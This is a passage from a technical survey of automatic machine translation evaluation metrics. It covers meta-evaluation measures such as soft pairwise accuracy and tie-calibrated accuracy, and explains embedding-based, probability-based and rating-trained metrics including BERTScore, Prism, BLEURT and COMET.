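Kocmi and colleagues also suspected that BLEU had influenced which systems were in their data. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new versions to show to raters. When an older Microsoft system was compared with a newer one, BLEU's accuracy was 99.4%, the highest of all the metrics. In comparisons with other companies' systems, which had not been filtered this way, its accuracy was 90.7%, against 98.4% for COMET. Developers had probably discarded improvements that didn't raise BLEU scores, so those cases never reached the data. This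 evidence is indirect, since nobody rated the discarded versions.

The paper recommends COMET as the main metric, with chrF as a second check and for languages that COMET does not support. It advises against using BLEU at all. It also recommends that researchers publish their systems' outputs, so that others can score them with better metrics later, and test whether metric differences are statistically significant. Ignoring insignificant differences raised COMET's accuracy from 83.4% to 95.1%, but people did see a significant difference in 17% of the pairs this excluded. Most of the systems translated to or from English and had plenty of training data, so the percentages may not hold for smaller languages.

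### Why good rankings can come from poor single scores

Suppose one system is better than another by 2 points out of 100 on every sentence, and a metric's score for each sentence has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between two such scores has an error of $20\sqrt{2}$, or about 28 points, so on a single sentence the metric scores the better system higher only 53% of the time. Averaging the difference over *n* sentences divides this error by $\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 sentences, the error is 0.9 points, and the metric ranks the two systems correctly 99% of the time.

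Some of this averaging happens within longer segments. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) found that segment-level accuracy rose as the researchers put more sentences into each segment, even for metrics trained only on single sentences.

Conversely, a metric might rank the translations of each sentence fairly well and still place a whole system wrongly because it slightly overrates that system's style every time. WMT therefore tests metrics at both levels, and the results can differ greatly. In 2025, according to Lavie and colleagues, the large language model GPT-4.1 was in the top group for ranking systems but in the 18th group for ranking single translations.

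### Soft pairwise accuracy

WMT adopted pairwise accuracy for ranking systems in 2021. It isn't sensitive to outliers, but it gives every pair of systems the same weight. In the example, X leads Y by one point in the human scores, which may be due to chance, yet that pair affects a metric's accuracy as much as the pair X and Z does.

Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to fix this. It uses *p*-values as a measure of how clearly a set of scores separates two systems. To compute one, a program takes the two systems' scores for each segment and swaps them at random or leaves them in place, then recalculates the difference between the averages. After 1,000 rounds, $p_{ij}$ is the share of rounds in which chance produced a difference at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that system *i* is clearly better, a value near 1 that *j* is clearly better, and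 0.5 that the scores do not separate them. The program does this once with the human ratings ($p^h$) and once with the metric's scores ($p^m$), and for *N* systems

$$SPA = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|\big)$$

Rounding every *p* to 0 or 1 turns this back into ordinary pairwise accuracy. The *p*-values for the four systems would depend on their segment scores, but they might look like this:

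| Pair | Human *p* | Metric *p* | Credit, ordinary | Credit, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.12 |
| W and Y | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.36 |
| X and Y | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Z and each of the others | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

SPA is 0.71, compared with 0.67 for pairwise accuracy. The metric gets partial credit for W and Y, which it ranked in the wrong order by an insignificant margin, and loses some credit for X and Y, which it ranked correctly but by a wider margin than the ratings supported.

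SPA also distinguishes between metrics that pairwise accuracy scores the same. On WMT's 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics had only 11 different pairwise accuracies, and five metrics shared one value. SPA gave each metric a different value. Across six datasets, using SPA increased the number of significant differences between metrics by 31% on average. WMT made SPA its official system-level measure in 2024 and kept it in 2025. Lavie and colleagues calculated both measures for 2025 and found that they ranked the metrics in nearly the same order, but SPA separated them into twice as many distinct groups.

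Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so they could show only that SPA is more stable and more discriminating. This supports its reliability but leaves open whether it rewards the right thing. It may not always do so, because a human *p*-value near 0.5 can mean either that two systems are equally good or that the ratings were too few and too noisy to tell. In the noisy case, SPA penalizes a metric that correctly detects a small difference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) suggests the more practical standard of ranking metrics by how much human annotation they save.

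### Segment accuracy with tie calibration

Ties are rare between whole systems but common between single translations. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) counted them in WMT's 2022 English–German data, which used MQM scores. Two translations of the same source had equal scores in 53% of pairs, usually because neither contained an error. Some metrics also produce many ties. GEMBA-GPT-4, a prompt that has GPT-4 rate a translation, gave equal scores to 70% of the pairs, while COMET-22 tied only 1.3%.

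WMT had used several versions of Kendall's *τ* for single translations, and none gave credit for a correctly predicted tie. GEMBA-GPT-4 came first of 18 metrics under one version and 15th under another. One version could be gamed because, if a metric gave all translations of a source the same score, the correlation for that source was undefined and WMT's calculation excluded it from the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one leading metric's scores to a few levels, its correlation rose by a wide margin because many of the difficult sources were excluded.

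Their replacement treats a tie as a prediction that can be right or wrong. Let *C* and *D* again be the pairs in the same and in the opposite order, $T_h$ the pairs tied only in the human scores, $T_m$ those tied only in the metric's, and $T_{hm}$ those tied in both. Then

$$acc_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

Suppose raters give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric 1 gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong and has an accuracy of 0.93. Metric 2 gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It misses all six ties, so its accuracy is 0.60. Three of the older versions of *τ* give Metric 2 a perfect score and Metric 1 a score of 0.78.

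A metric with finely graded scores almost never produces an exact tie, so this formula alone would be unfair to it. Tie calibration therefore counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold *ε*, set to the value that gives the metric its highest accuracy. For Metric 2, an *ε* of 1.5 turns five pairs of neighbouring scores into ties. Three of these ties are correct and two are not, so accuracy rises from 9 to 10 out of 15. WMT computes accuracy over all systems' translations of each source segment, then averages across segments. The calibrated measure is written $acc^*_{eq}$.

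As a baseline, Deutsch and colleagues included a dummy metric that called every pair a tie. It scored 0.534 on the English–German data, and the best real metric scored 0.605. Much of the real metrics' scores also comes from ties; COMET-22 recognised tied pairs much more reliably than it ordered the rest. Flawless translations are hard to recognise, however. Agrawal and Farinhas (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, tested metrics on translations in which annotators had found no errors and concluded that metrics often overestimate or underestimate quality.

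The threshold *ε* comes from the same test data it is used to score and may not carry over to other data. For Chinese–English, the best *ε* for 2021 did not suit 2022, probably because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%. A user who wants to know what score difference to ignore cannot simply copy a published *ε*.

### Sentinel metrics

With so many possible measures, researchers need a way to test them. In 2024, Stefano Perrella and colleagues proposed using sentinel metrics, which they trained on human ratings but without information that any real evaluation requires. One sentinel receives only the source, another only the reference, and a third only the translation, so none can detect whether a translation is faithful. The translation-only sentinel, for example, would have to judge "I don't speak Spanish!" without knowing that the Italian source was about the Italian language.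 If a sentinel ranks high, something is wrong with the meta-evaluation or the test data.

If researchers pool the translations of all source sentences into one correlation, a metric can do well just by recognising difficult sentences, because systems tend to translate those worse. The source-only sentinel, a metric that uses only the source sentence, shows this flaw. WMT avoids it by comparing only translations of the same source. The sentinel then gives every candidate the same score and gets credit only for ties.

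The translation-only sentinel is harder to keep low in the rankings, because bad translations are often visibly clumsy. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports that it averaged 0.650 in WMT's 2024 ranking, above chrF at 0.608 and BLEU at 0.589, which both use a reference. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) found that on the 2024 English–German data it came sixth under tie-calibrated accuracy but 16th under an alternative measure, which correlates the sizes of the score differences between translations of the same source. That favours the alternative, although a low rank for the sentinels doesn't prove that the other metrics are in the right order. In 2025 the sentinels ranked low at both levels.

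### The noise ceiling

A perfect metric would still not agree perfectly with human ratings, because the ratings contain random error. Let *t* be the average rating that a segment would get from endlessly many raters of the same kind, and *R* the reliability of the ratings actually collected. If the rating errors are independent of the metric's scores, then

$$r(m, h) = r(m, t)\,\sqrt{R}$$

Since $r(m,t)$ cannot exceed 1, a metric's expected correlation with the ratings is at most $\sqrt{R}$. SummEval's expert coherence ratings have a reliability of 0.56 for one rater and 0.79 for the average of three, so the limits are 0.75 and 0.89. A correlation of 0.70 is therefore close to the limit for single ratings but well below it for the three-expert average.

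Two experts' single ratings would correlate at only 0.56, because both contain random error. A metric can therefore agree with a rater better than a second rater does. WMT's 2025 ESA data included a second set of ratings, which the organisers could score as if it were a metric. That score is a useful comparison, but it is lower than the highest score a metric could reach. In 2024, each English–German and Japanese–Chinese segment had only one rater, so those ratings alone are not enough to determine that limit.

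Pairwise accuracy also has a ceiling. If X is slightly better than Y, but a human evaluation of that size would show it only 70% of the time, a perfect metric will be marked wrong on that pair the other 30% of the time. If the evaluation is certain to order the other five pairs correctly, the metric's expected accuracy is 0.95. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends that organisers publish such an upper bound beside the results. In the Microsoft data, COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% on all pairs to 99.2% on those where the human difference was significant at the 0.001 level. The rise is partly due to removing pairs that the raters could not reliably order, and partly due to the remaining pairs being easier for any metric.

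The ceiling accounts only for random error. If raters share a habit, such as preferring literal translations, its effect is part of *t*, and a metric trained on their ratings can get closer to the ceiling by learning that habit.

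## Translation metrics learned without human ratings

A metric trained without human ratings uses a model that learned from ordinary text, for example by predicting missing words. Such a model has to represent which words and phrases can replace one another. The metric can then score a translation either by how similar the model's internal representations of the translation and the reference are, or by how probable the translation is under the model, given the reference. Because the metric is not trained on ratings, it cannot learn the raters' habits from them.

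### Contextual embeddings and BERTScore

Language models represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. In older methods such as word2vec, a word has the same vector everywhere, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". BERT, which Google published in 2018, produces contextual embeddings, which change with the rest of the sentence. Google trained BERT by hiding some of the words in a large body of text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. BERT has 12 or 24 layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from all the vectors in the layer below.

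The similarity of two vectors is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, built a metric on these cosines. Their program runs the reference and the output through the model separately and takes each token's vector from one layer. It computes the cosine for every pair of a reference token and an output token, then matches each token with the most similar one in the other sentence. Recall averages these best matches over the reference's tokens, and precision averages them over the output's. If the reference has *m* tokens, the output has *n*, and $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between reference token *i* and output token *j*, then

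$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, c_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, c_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The cosines for the reference "We don't speak Italian." and candidate A, "I don't speak Spanish!", might look like this. The values are invented for illustration.

| Reference token | I | don't | speak | Spanish | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | **0.80** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
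| don't | 0.45 | **0.95** | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| speak | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.95** | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.25 |
| . | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | **0.80** |

The highest values in the five rows average 0.87, and the columns have the same maxima, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.87. In candidate B, "Italian is not a language we speak.", every reference token has a close match, so recall might be 0.89. But "is" and "a" resemble nothing in the reference, which could lower precision to 0.76 and F1 to 0.82. B no longer scores zero, as it did with BLEU, but it still scores lower than the wrong translation.

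Another model's values might reverse that order. But "Spanish" would probably stay close to "Italian", because a model that learns by filling blanks gives similar vectors to words that fit the same blanks, as these two do in "We don't speak ___". If candidate A had "Italian" in place of "Spanish" and the other cosines stayed the same, its score would rise by only 0.03, or by less than 0.01 in a sentence of 20 tokens.

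Zhang and his co-authors found almost the same error in real data when they ranked 560 German–English translations from 2016 by human score and by BERTScore. One translation referred to a lack of knowledge of English instead of German. People ranked it 558th, and BERTScore ranked it 131st. People ranked a translation with the wrong day of the week 413th, and BERTScore ranked it 135th. A translation with a correct conversion, "about 1,80 metres" for "about 5ft 11in", came 124th in the human ranking and 551st by BERTScore. The paper presents these cases because the two rankings disagree strongly, so they don't show how common such errors are.

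BERTScore handles word order better than word matching does. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. On a test set of such pairs, BERTScore gave a true paraphrase a higher score than a false one 69% of the time, compared with 53% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

### What YiSi-1 and MoverScore change

Lo (2019), in *YiSi*, named a family of metrics after the Cantonese word for "meaning". YiSi-1 also matches tokens by cosine, but it gives rare tokens more weight and counts recall more heavily than precision:

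$$\text{YiSi} = \frac{P R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

Neither change corrects the ranking in the Italian example. If "Italian" counts four times as much as any other token, candidate A's recall falls only from 0.87 to 0.86, because the cosine between "Italian" and "Spanish" is high. Giving recall more weight raises B's score from 0.82 to 0.85, which is still below A's. YiSi-1 can also use a parser to label who did what to whom and then compare the matching roles, but this made little difference to its results.

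YiSi-1 used word2vec in 2018 and BERT in 2019, so comparing the two versions shows fairly directly what contextual embeddings added. The table shows segment-level Kendall correlations with the 2018 WMT ratings, averaged over seven language pairs into English.

| Metric | Trained on ratings? | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-2 (reference-free) | no | 0.125 |
| BLEU | no | 0.234 |
| chrF | no | 0.287 |
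| YiSi-1 with word2vec | no | 0.305 |
| RUSE | yes | 0.325 |
| YiSi-1 with BERT | no | 0.363 |
| BERTScore | no | 0.365 |

BERTScore and the newer YiSi-1 both beat RUSE, a metric trained on earlier WMT ratings. RUSE was built on older sentence embeddings, so this result doesn't show that the ratings were useless. The test also suited metrics that measure similarity to a reference, because WMT's raters that year judged how well the output's meaning agreed with the reference's. YiSi-2, which compares the output with the source using a multilingual BERT, did worse than BLEU.

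At the system level, BERTScore's Pearson correlation with human ratings was above 0.98 for six of the seven language pairs. For Turkish–English it was 0.50, and only 0.05 using recall alone. That pair had only five systems, too few to tell whether the low correlations were due to chance or a real weakness in the metric.

BERTScore lets several tokens share one partner. An output that repeats "Italian" five times would therefore get high precision, and only recall would suffer. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, prevent this by treating the comparison as a transport problem. Each sentence has a total weight of 1, spread over its tokens, and the metric looks for the cheapest way to move the output's weight onto the reference. If $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the vectors of output token *i* and reference token *j*, and $F_{ij}$ is the weight moved between them, the distance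 between the sentences is

$$\min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j F_{ij} = f_i, \quad \sum_i F_{ij} = g_j$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the weights of the tokens. One token's weight may go to several partners, but every reference token must receive exactly its share.

On WMT's 2017 data for seven language pairs into English, MoverScore's segment-level Pearson correlation with human ratings averaged 0.743, compared with 0.719 for BERTScore and 0.685 for RUSE. Besides using a different matching method from BERTScore, MoverScore combined several layers of BERT and used a version further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When Zhang and colleagues gave BERTScore the same additions, it beat MoverScore in four of the seven pairs. The vectors matter far more than the matching method. With word2vec in place of BERT, MoverScore's transport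 method reached only 0.471.

### Prism: the output as a paraphrase

Translation models produce text one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input and the tokens so far. A program normally uses these probabilities to write a translation, but it can also feed in a finished text and record the probability of each token in it. For a text *y* and an input *x*, the average log-probability is

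$$H(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

This is at most 0, and higher values mean a more probable text.

Thompson and Post (2020) introduced Prism in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*. They trained one model on about 100 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. To score an English output, they gave the model the English reference as input and treated the output as its "translation" into English, a task that was not in its training data. An ordinary paraphrasing model would be less suitable because it is trained to change the wording, whereas a metric should score an exact copy of the reference highly. In Prism's model, such a copy is close to the most probable output.

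The table shows their scores for the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." The last column is the cosine between whole-sentence embeddings from a system called LASER.

| Output | *H* | BLEU | LASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | −0.13 | 100.0 | 1.000 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −0.57 | 41.1 | 0.918 |
| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | −0.99 | 70.8 | 0.960 |
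| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −1.06 | 78.3 | 0.957 |

BLEU and LASER both score the wrong city above the correct paraphrase, but the translation model ranks them correctly. It gives "attended" a probability of about 13% and "Berlin" about one in 31,000. This is probably because a translation model learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing. "Madrid" and "Berlin" occur in similar sentences, but translators almost never replace one with the other. The same should hold for "Italian" and "Spanish".

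A comparison with mBART supports this explanation. That model learned to restore damaged text in many languages, without translations, and used far more computing power than Prism. Its segment-level correlation for English–Czech was 0.345, compared with 0.582 for Prism.

The direction of scoring matters because the two directions catch different errors. Given the reference "We don't speak Italian.", the output "We don't speak." contains no improbable word, and the only surprise is that it stops early. In the other direction, "Italian" is hard to predict from "We don't speak." Thompson and Post noticed that the model penalised missing content less than added content, so Prism averages both directions:

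$$\text{Prism} = \tfrac{1}{2}H(\text{output} \mid \text{reference}) + \tfrac{1}{2}H(\text{reference} \mid \text{output})$$

The reference-free version, Prism-src, uses only $H(\text{output} \mid \text{source})$.

On WMT's 2019 segment-level data, Prism beat or statistically tied every earlier metric in 17 of 18 language pairs. Its lead was largest for translation into languages other than English. For English–German, it scored 0.427 and BERTScore scored 0.345. When Thompson and Post kept only the top four systems in each pair, Prism's system-level correlation stayed positive in all 18, while BERTScore's fell to −0.72 for English–German. Correlations over four systems are unstable, as the 2019 contest showed, but positive correlations in all 18 pairs are less likely to be due to chance.

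Prism's model generally translated much worse than the systems it ranked. Its Chinese–English translations scored about 19 BLEU points below those of the best entry. Using a reference compensated for this weakness. Prism was significantly better than Prism-src, which uses no reference, in every language pair except German–Czech, the only pair in which Prism's model translated better than all the entries. This suggests that a model needs a reference to evaluate stronger translators but not weaker ones, which may also explain why Prism-src did worse than BLEU on Microsoft's commercial systems.

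### BARTScore and the choice of direction

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, applied the same average log-probability to BART, an existing English model that had learned to restore damaged text. No new model had to be trained from scratch, and the metric could be used for summaries and other texts as well as translations. The user chooses a direction to suit the question:

| Input | Text scored | What lowers the score |
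|---|---|---|
| Source | Output | Content without support in the source |
| Reference | Output | Content that the reference lacks |
| Output | Reference | Content that the output has left out |

For translation, Yuan and his co-authors averaged the scores from the two directions that use the reference. For summaries, where source and output are in the same language, they could score the output directly from the source. In a test with 373 pairs of summary sentences, each pair with one sentence true to the source and one not, BART with extra training on news summaries chose the true sentence 84% of the time, matching the human baseline.

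The paper's results for translation are segment-level Kendall correlations on WMT 2019 data, averaged over seven language pairs into English. COMET and BLEURT were trained on human ratings.

| Metric | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.206 |
| BARTScore, plain BART | 0.281 |
| BERTScore | 0.317 |
| BARTScore, after training on summaries | 0.317 |
| BLEURT | 0.325 |
| Prism | 0.326 |
| BARTScore, after further training on paraphrases | 0.331 |
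| BARTScore, with a prompt as well | 0.337 |
| COMET | 0.339 |

Plain BART did worse than BERTScore. Most of the later improvement came from training on summaries and on 30,000 paraphrases, which again suggests that a model's probabilities measure meaning better if it has learned from texts with the same content. The prompt added the phrase "such as" to the text, and nearly all of the resulting gain came from German–English, where the correlation rose from 0.205 to 0.238. The phrase has no obvious connection with translation quality, so the score is evidently sensitive to wording that should not matter.

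### Gains and costs of doing without ratings

These metrics work where nobody has collected ratings. *Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (2026), a study of translation from Coptic, uses BERTScore as its main metric and cites BERTScore's agreement with human raters at WMT in 2025. An unsupervised metric is also less tied to the systems, subjects and rating methods of past contests. This may have helped YiSi-1 and BERTScore rank near the top at the segment level in 2025. However, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* ranks them 14th and 23rd for single Japanese–English translations from 2023.

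These metrics still depend on human ratings for a few settings. Zhang and colleagues used WMT's 2016 ratings to choose a BERT layer, and Lo adopted their choices. Thompson and Post used the 2018 data to decide how to combine the two directions, and Yuan and colleagues used it to select "such as" from a set of candidate phrases. As with METEOR's three constants, so few settings leave little room for learning raters' habits, but a developer working in a new language has to assume that the settings carry over.

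A more serious objection is that similarity to a reference is not the same as adequacy. Even with perfect vectors, such a metric would penalise an output for improving on a poor reference. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the human reference ranked above every system with pairs in which it ranked in the middle or lower. System-level correlation was lower in the second group, by 0.16 for YiSi-1 and 0.15 for BERTScore. The problem will grow as systems improve. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of metrics and imperfect references, notes that BERTScore is still widely used to compare systems.

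Probability-based metrics are biased towards expected wording. In the Madrid example, "attended" lowers the total log-probability by about 3 compared with an exact copy, and "Berlin" lowers it by about 10. Four harmless rewordings of that size would therefore lower the total more than naming the wrong city. Without a reference, the bias can be worse. UvA-MT, a metric entered at WMT in 2025, scored each translation by its average likelihood under a language model, without using human ratings. Its system-level agreement with people was 0.466, below the 0.509 of the source-only sentinel. The same language model was also one of the translation systems being evaluated, so the metric scored some of that model's own output.

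Both approaches also depend on which languages are in the underlying model's training data. Prism's training data had no Gujarati, and its correlation for English–Gujarati was 0.313, while a metric based on character edits reached 0.568. Multilingual BERT covers 104 languages, but BERTScore is less stable in those with little training text. For languages without any suitable model, Lo provides YiSi-0, which replaces cosine similarity with the longest run of characters that two words share. On the 2018 data, YiSi-0 did about as well as chrF.

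## Translation metrics trained on human ratings

A metric trained on human ratings can learn that naming the wrong language is a serious error, one that BERTScore tends to miss. But ratings are expensive, and the first researchers to train translation metrics looked for a way to avoid using them.

### Telling human translations from machine translations

In *A machine learning approach to the automatic evaluation of machine translation*, Corston-Oliver, Gamon and Brockett (2001) trained a classifier to decide whether a sentence was written by a person or a machine. Training it requires human text and a system's translations of the same material, but no human ratings. They used 200,000 English sentences from software manuals, half written by people and half produced by Microsoft's Spanish–English system. For each sentence, they computed 46 features, such as the length of its noun phrases,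 its share of pronouns and how predictable its words were to a language model. The classifier, a decision tree, applied a series of simple tests to these features. It was right on 82.9% of 20,000 held-out sentences, where guessing would give 50%. As the translation system improved, its output should become harder to distinguish from human text, so a fall in the classifier's accuracy would measure progress.

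The tree uses only the English sentence, so it can judge fluency but not meaning, as Corston-Oliver and colleagues acknowledged. It would probably classify "I don't speak Spanish!" as human, whatever the source sentence meant, because it is ordinary English.

Kulesza and Shieber (2004), in *A Learning Approach to Improving Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, kept the human-or-machine question but compared each sentence with three references. Their nine features came from existing metrics: five n-gram precisions, two length ratios and two counts of word errors. The classifier was a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two groups of examples. If *x* holds a sentence's features, and training has set the weights *w* and the constant *b*, the score is the signed distance from that boundary:

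$$f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle - b$$

Here ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ is an inner product, a kind of weighted sum. The score is low for translations far on the machine side of the boundary and high for those on the human side. On 633 translations from one Chinese–English system, it correlated at 0.38 with human ratings, compared with 0.29 for the best standard metric and 0.46 for a second human judge.

Kulesza and Shieber had two objections to training on ratings directly. A large set of ratings would be slow and costly to collect, and it would go out of date because newer systems make different errors from those in the training data.

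### Regression on hand-made features

In *A Re-examination of Machine Learning Approaches for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, Albrecht and Hwa (2007) argued that regression, which trains a model to predict the rating itself, works better than training a classifier to judge whether a text looks human. Kulesza and Shieber had found that more accurate classifiers made better metrics, but Albrecht and Hwa sampled a wider range of settings and found only a loose connection. Among classifiers with about 80% accuracy, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.35.

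For their own metric, they used 5,514 translations from six Chinese–English systems, each graded by two judges. With Kulesza and Shieber's nine features, about 1,000 training examples were enough. With a larger set of 53 features, some based on sentence structure, the metric outperformed METEOR after about 2,000 examples, so the amount of human rating required was manageable. To see whether the metric went out of date, they tested it on other years and on another source language. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings.

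| Test data | Regression | Classifier | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English | 0.466 | 0.384 | 0.423 | 0.431 |
| Chinese–English, 2002 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.269 | 0.290 |
| Chinese–English, 2004 | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.588 | 0.563 |

Regression ranked first in each test, though the systems tested were at most a year older or newer than those in the training data. The trained metric was limited more by its features, which were existing metrics. None of these agreed well with the human judges on one of the 2004 systems, so the trained metric failed there too.

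BEER, by Stanojević and Sima'an (2014), learned from WMT's relative rankings instead of grades. Its score is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, mainly matches of words and character runs and measures of word order. Training looks for weights *w* that put the translation people preferred ahead:

$$w \cdot \phi(\text{better}) > w \cdot \phi(\text{worse})$$

Trained weights could not add information that the features lacked. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) lists segment-level Kendall correlations for WMT's 2017 translations into English. The trained metric BEER scored 0.391, and an untrained version of chrF that also counts whole words scored 0.396.

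RUSE, which Hiroki Shimanaka and colleagues published in 2018, replaced the hand-made features with sentence embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole sentence. A small network predicted the rating from the vectors of the output and the reference, along with their products and differences. Training on the ratings changed only this network and left the models that produced the vectors fixed. If those models gave "We don't speak Spanish." and "We don't speak Italian." nearly the same vector, training could do little to separate them.

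### BLEURT: practice on damaged sentences

BLEURT lets the ratings change the vectors as well. Its input is the reference and the output joined into one sequence, so that every layer of BERT can relate the words of one sentence to those of the other. A marker at the start of the sequence gets a vector *v* of its own, and the predicted rating is

$$\hat y = W v + b$$

Training adjusts *W*, *b* and all of BERT's weights to reduce the squared difference between $\hat y$ and the human rating. Adjusting BERT's weights is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new task.

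BERT has hundreds of millions of weights, and the training set for the 2017 test had only 5,360 ratings. A model this large can fit so few examples without learning much that applies to new ones. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained BERT on 6.5 million sentence pairs before training it on the ratings. A program had made these pairs from 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. In some pairs, BERT had filled in blanks, which might turn "We don't speak Italian" into "We don't speak Spanish." In others, translation models had translated the sentence into another language and back, which gives a paraphrase, sometimes with realistic errors. The program also deleted random words from about 30% of these altered sentences.

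Nobody rated these pairs. Instead, BLEURT learned to predict nine automatic signals for each of them. These were the scores of BLEU, ROUGE (an overlap metric from summarisation) and BERTScore; four probabilities that translating one sentence into French or German and back would produce the other; a classifier's verdict on whether one sentence follows from the other; and whether the pair came from back-translation or from filling blanks. With *M* pairs, targets $\tau_k$, predictions $\hat\tau_k$ and a weight $\gamma_k$ for each signal, the loss is

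$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\gamma_k\,\ell_k(\tau_k^m, \hat\tau_k^m)$$

where $\ell_k$ is a squared error for scores and a classification loss for the two signals that are categories. For the Spanish and Italian pair, the overlap scores would be high, but the classifier should show that neither sentence follows from the other. When Sellam and colleagues tried the signals separately, BERTScore, the classifier and the back-translation probabilities helped, while BLEU and ROUGE did slight harm.

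On WMT's 2017 data, BLEURT's average Kendall correlation was 0.625 with the extra stage and 0.598 without it. The better of two BERTScore versions reached 0.580. On the 2019 data, where BLEURT had 147,691 ratings to train on, the extra stage raised the correlation only from 0.332 to 0.338. BLEURT and BERTScore tied on WMT's official measure for that year.

Sellam and colleagues then tested Kulesza and Shieber's second objection, that training data goes out of date. They simulated progress in translation by keeping mostly low-rated translations for training and mostly high-rated ones for testing. A "skew factor" set how far apart the two groups' ratings were. They chose the 2017 data because each translation had 15 ratings, enough that a new set of ratings would give nearly the same average.

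All metrics did worse as the test translations got better, since good translations are harder to rank. Without the extra stage, BLEURT fell below BERTScore once the training data had a skew of 1.0, and below BLEU from 1.5. With it, BLEURT stayed ahead until the skew reached 3.0. At that skew, the training data was only 11.9% of the original set and consisted of bad translations, while the test data consisted of excellent ones. The objection therefore holds for a model fine-tuned on ratings alone. But all the translations in this test came from the same year's systems, so it simulated a rise in quality but not the new kinds of error that a new kind of system might make.

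### COMET: source, output and reference

BLEURT ignored the source text. It was also limited to English output, because the BERT model it uses had learned from English text. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), from the translation company Unbabel, removed both limits. It uses XLM-RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT that had learned from text in about 100 languages.

The same encoder processes the source, the output and the reference, one at a time. Each layer $\ell$ gives token *j* a vector $e_j^{(\ell)}$. Earlier work had shown that the last layer is often not the best one for evaluation, so COMET learns how much to use each:

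$$e_j = \mu \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, e_j^{(\ell)}$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$, which are positive and add up to 1, and the scale $\mu$. The pooling step then averages over all tokens to give one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the output and *r* for the reference.

COMET next combines the three vectors in the way RUSE did, coordinate by coordinate:

$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

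The sign ⊙ means multiplying matching coordinates. If the vectors had only two coordinates, with *h* = (2, −1) and *r* = (2, 1), the product would be (4, −1) and the absolute difference would be (0, 2). Both show that the texts agree on the first coordinate and disagree on the second. Rei and colleagues left out *s* itself because adding it barely changed the results. They suspected that the encoder places different languages in slightly different spaces, which would make the raw source vector hard to use.

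A small network turns *x* into a predicted score $\hat y$, and training minimises the mean squared error over *N* examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$$

During the first pass through the data, training updates only the network on top of the encoder. After that, it also updates the encoder, but in smaller steps so that the encoder keeps what it has already learned.

Rei and colleagues trained COMET-HTER on 173,000 translations to predict how much editing a translation needs, and COMET-MQM on 12,000 translated customer-support messages with MQM scores.

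A third model, COMET-RANK, learned from pairs of translations in WMT's DA data whose scores were more than 25 points apart. It has no network on top and uses the distances *d* between vectors. If $h^+$ is the better translation and $h^-$ the worse, the triplet loss for the reference is

$$L(r, h^+, h^-) = \max\{0,\; d(r,h^+) - d(r,h^-) + \epsilon\}$$

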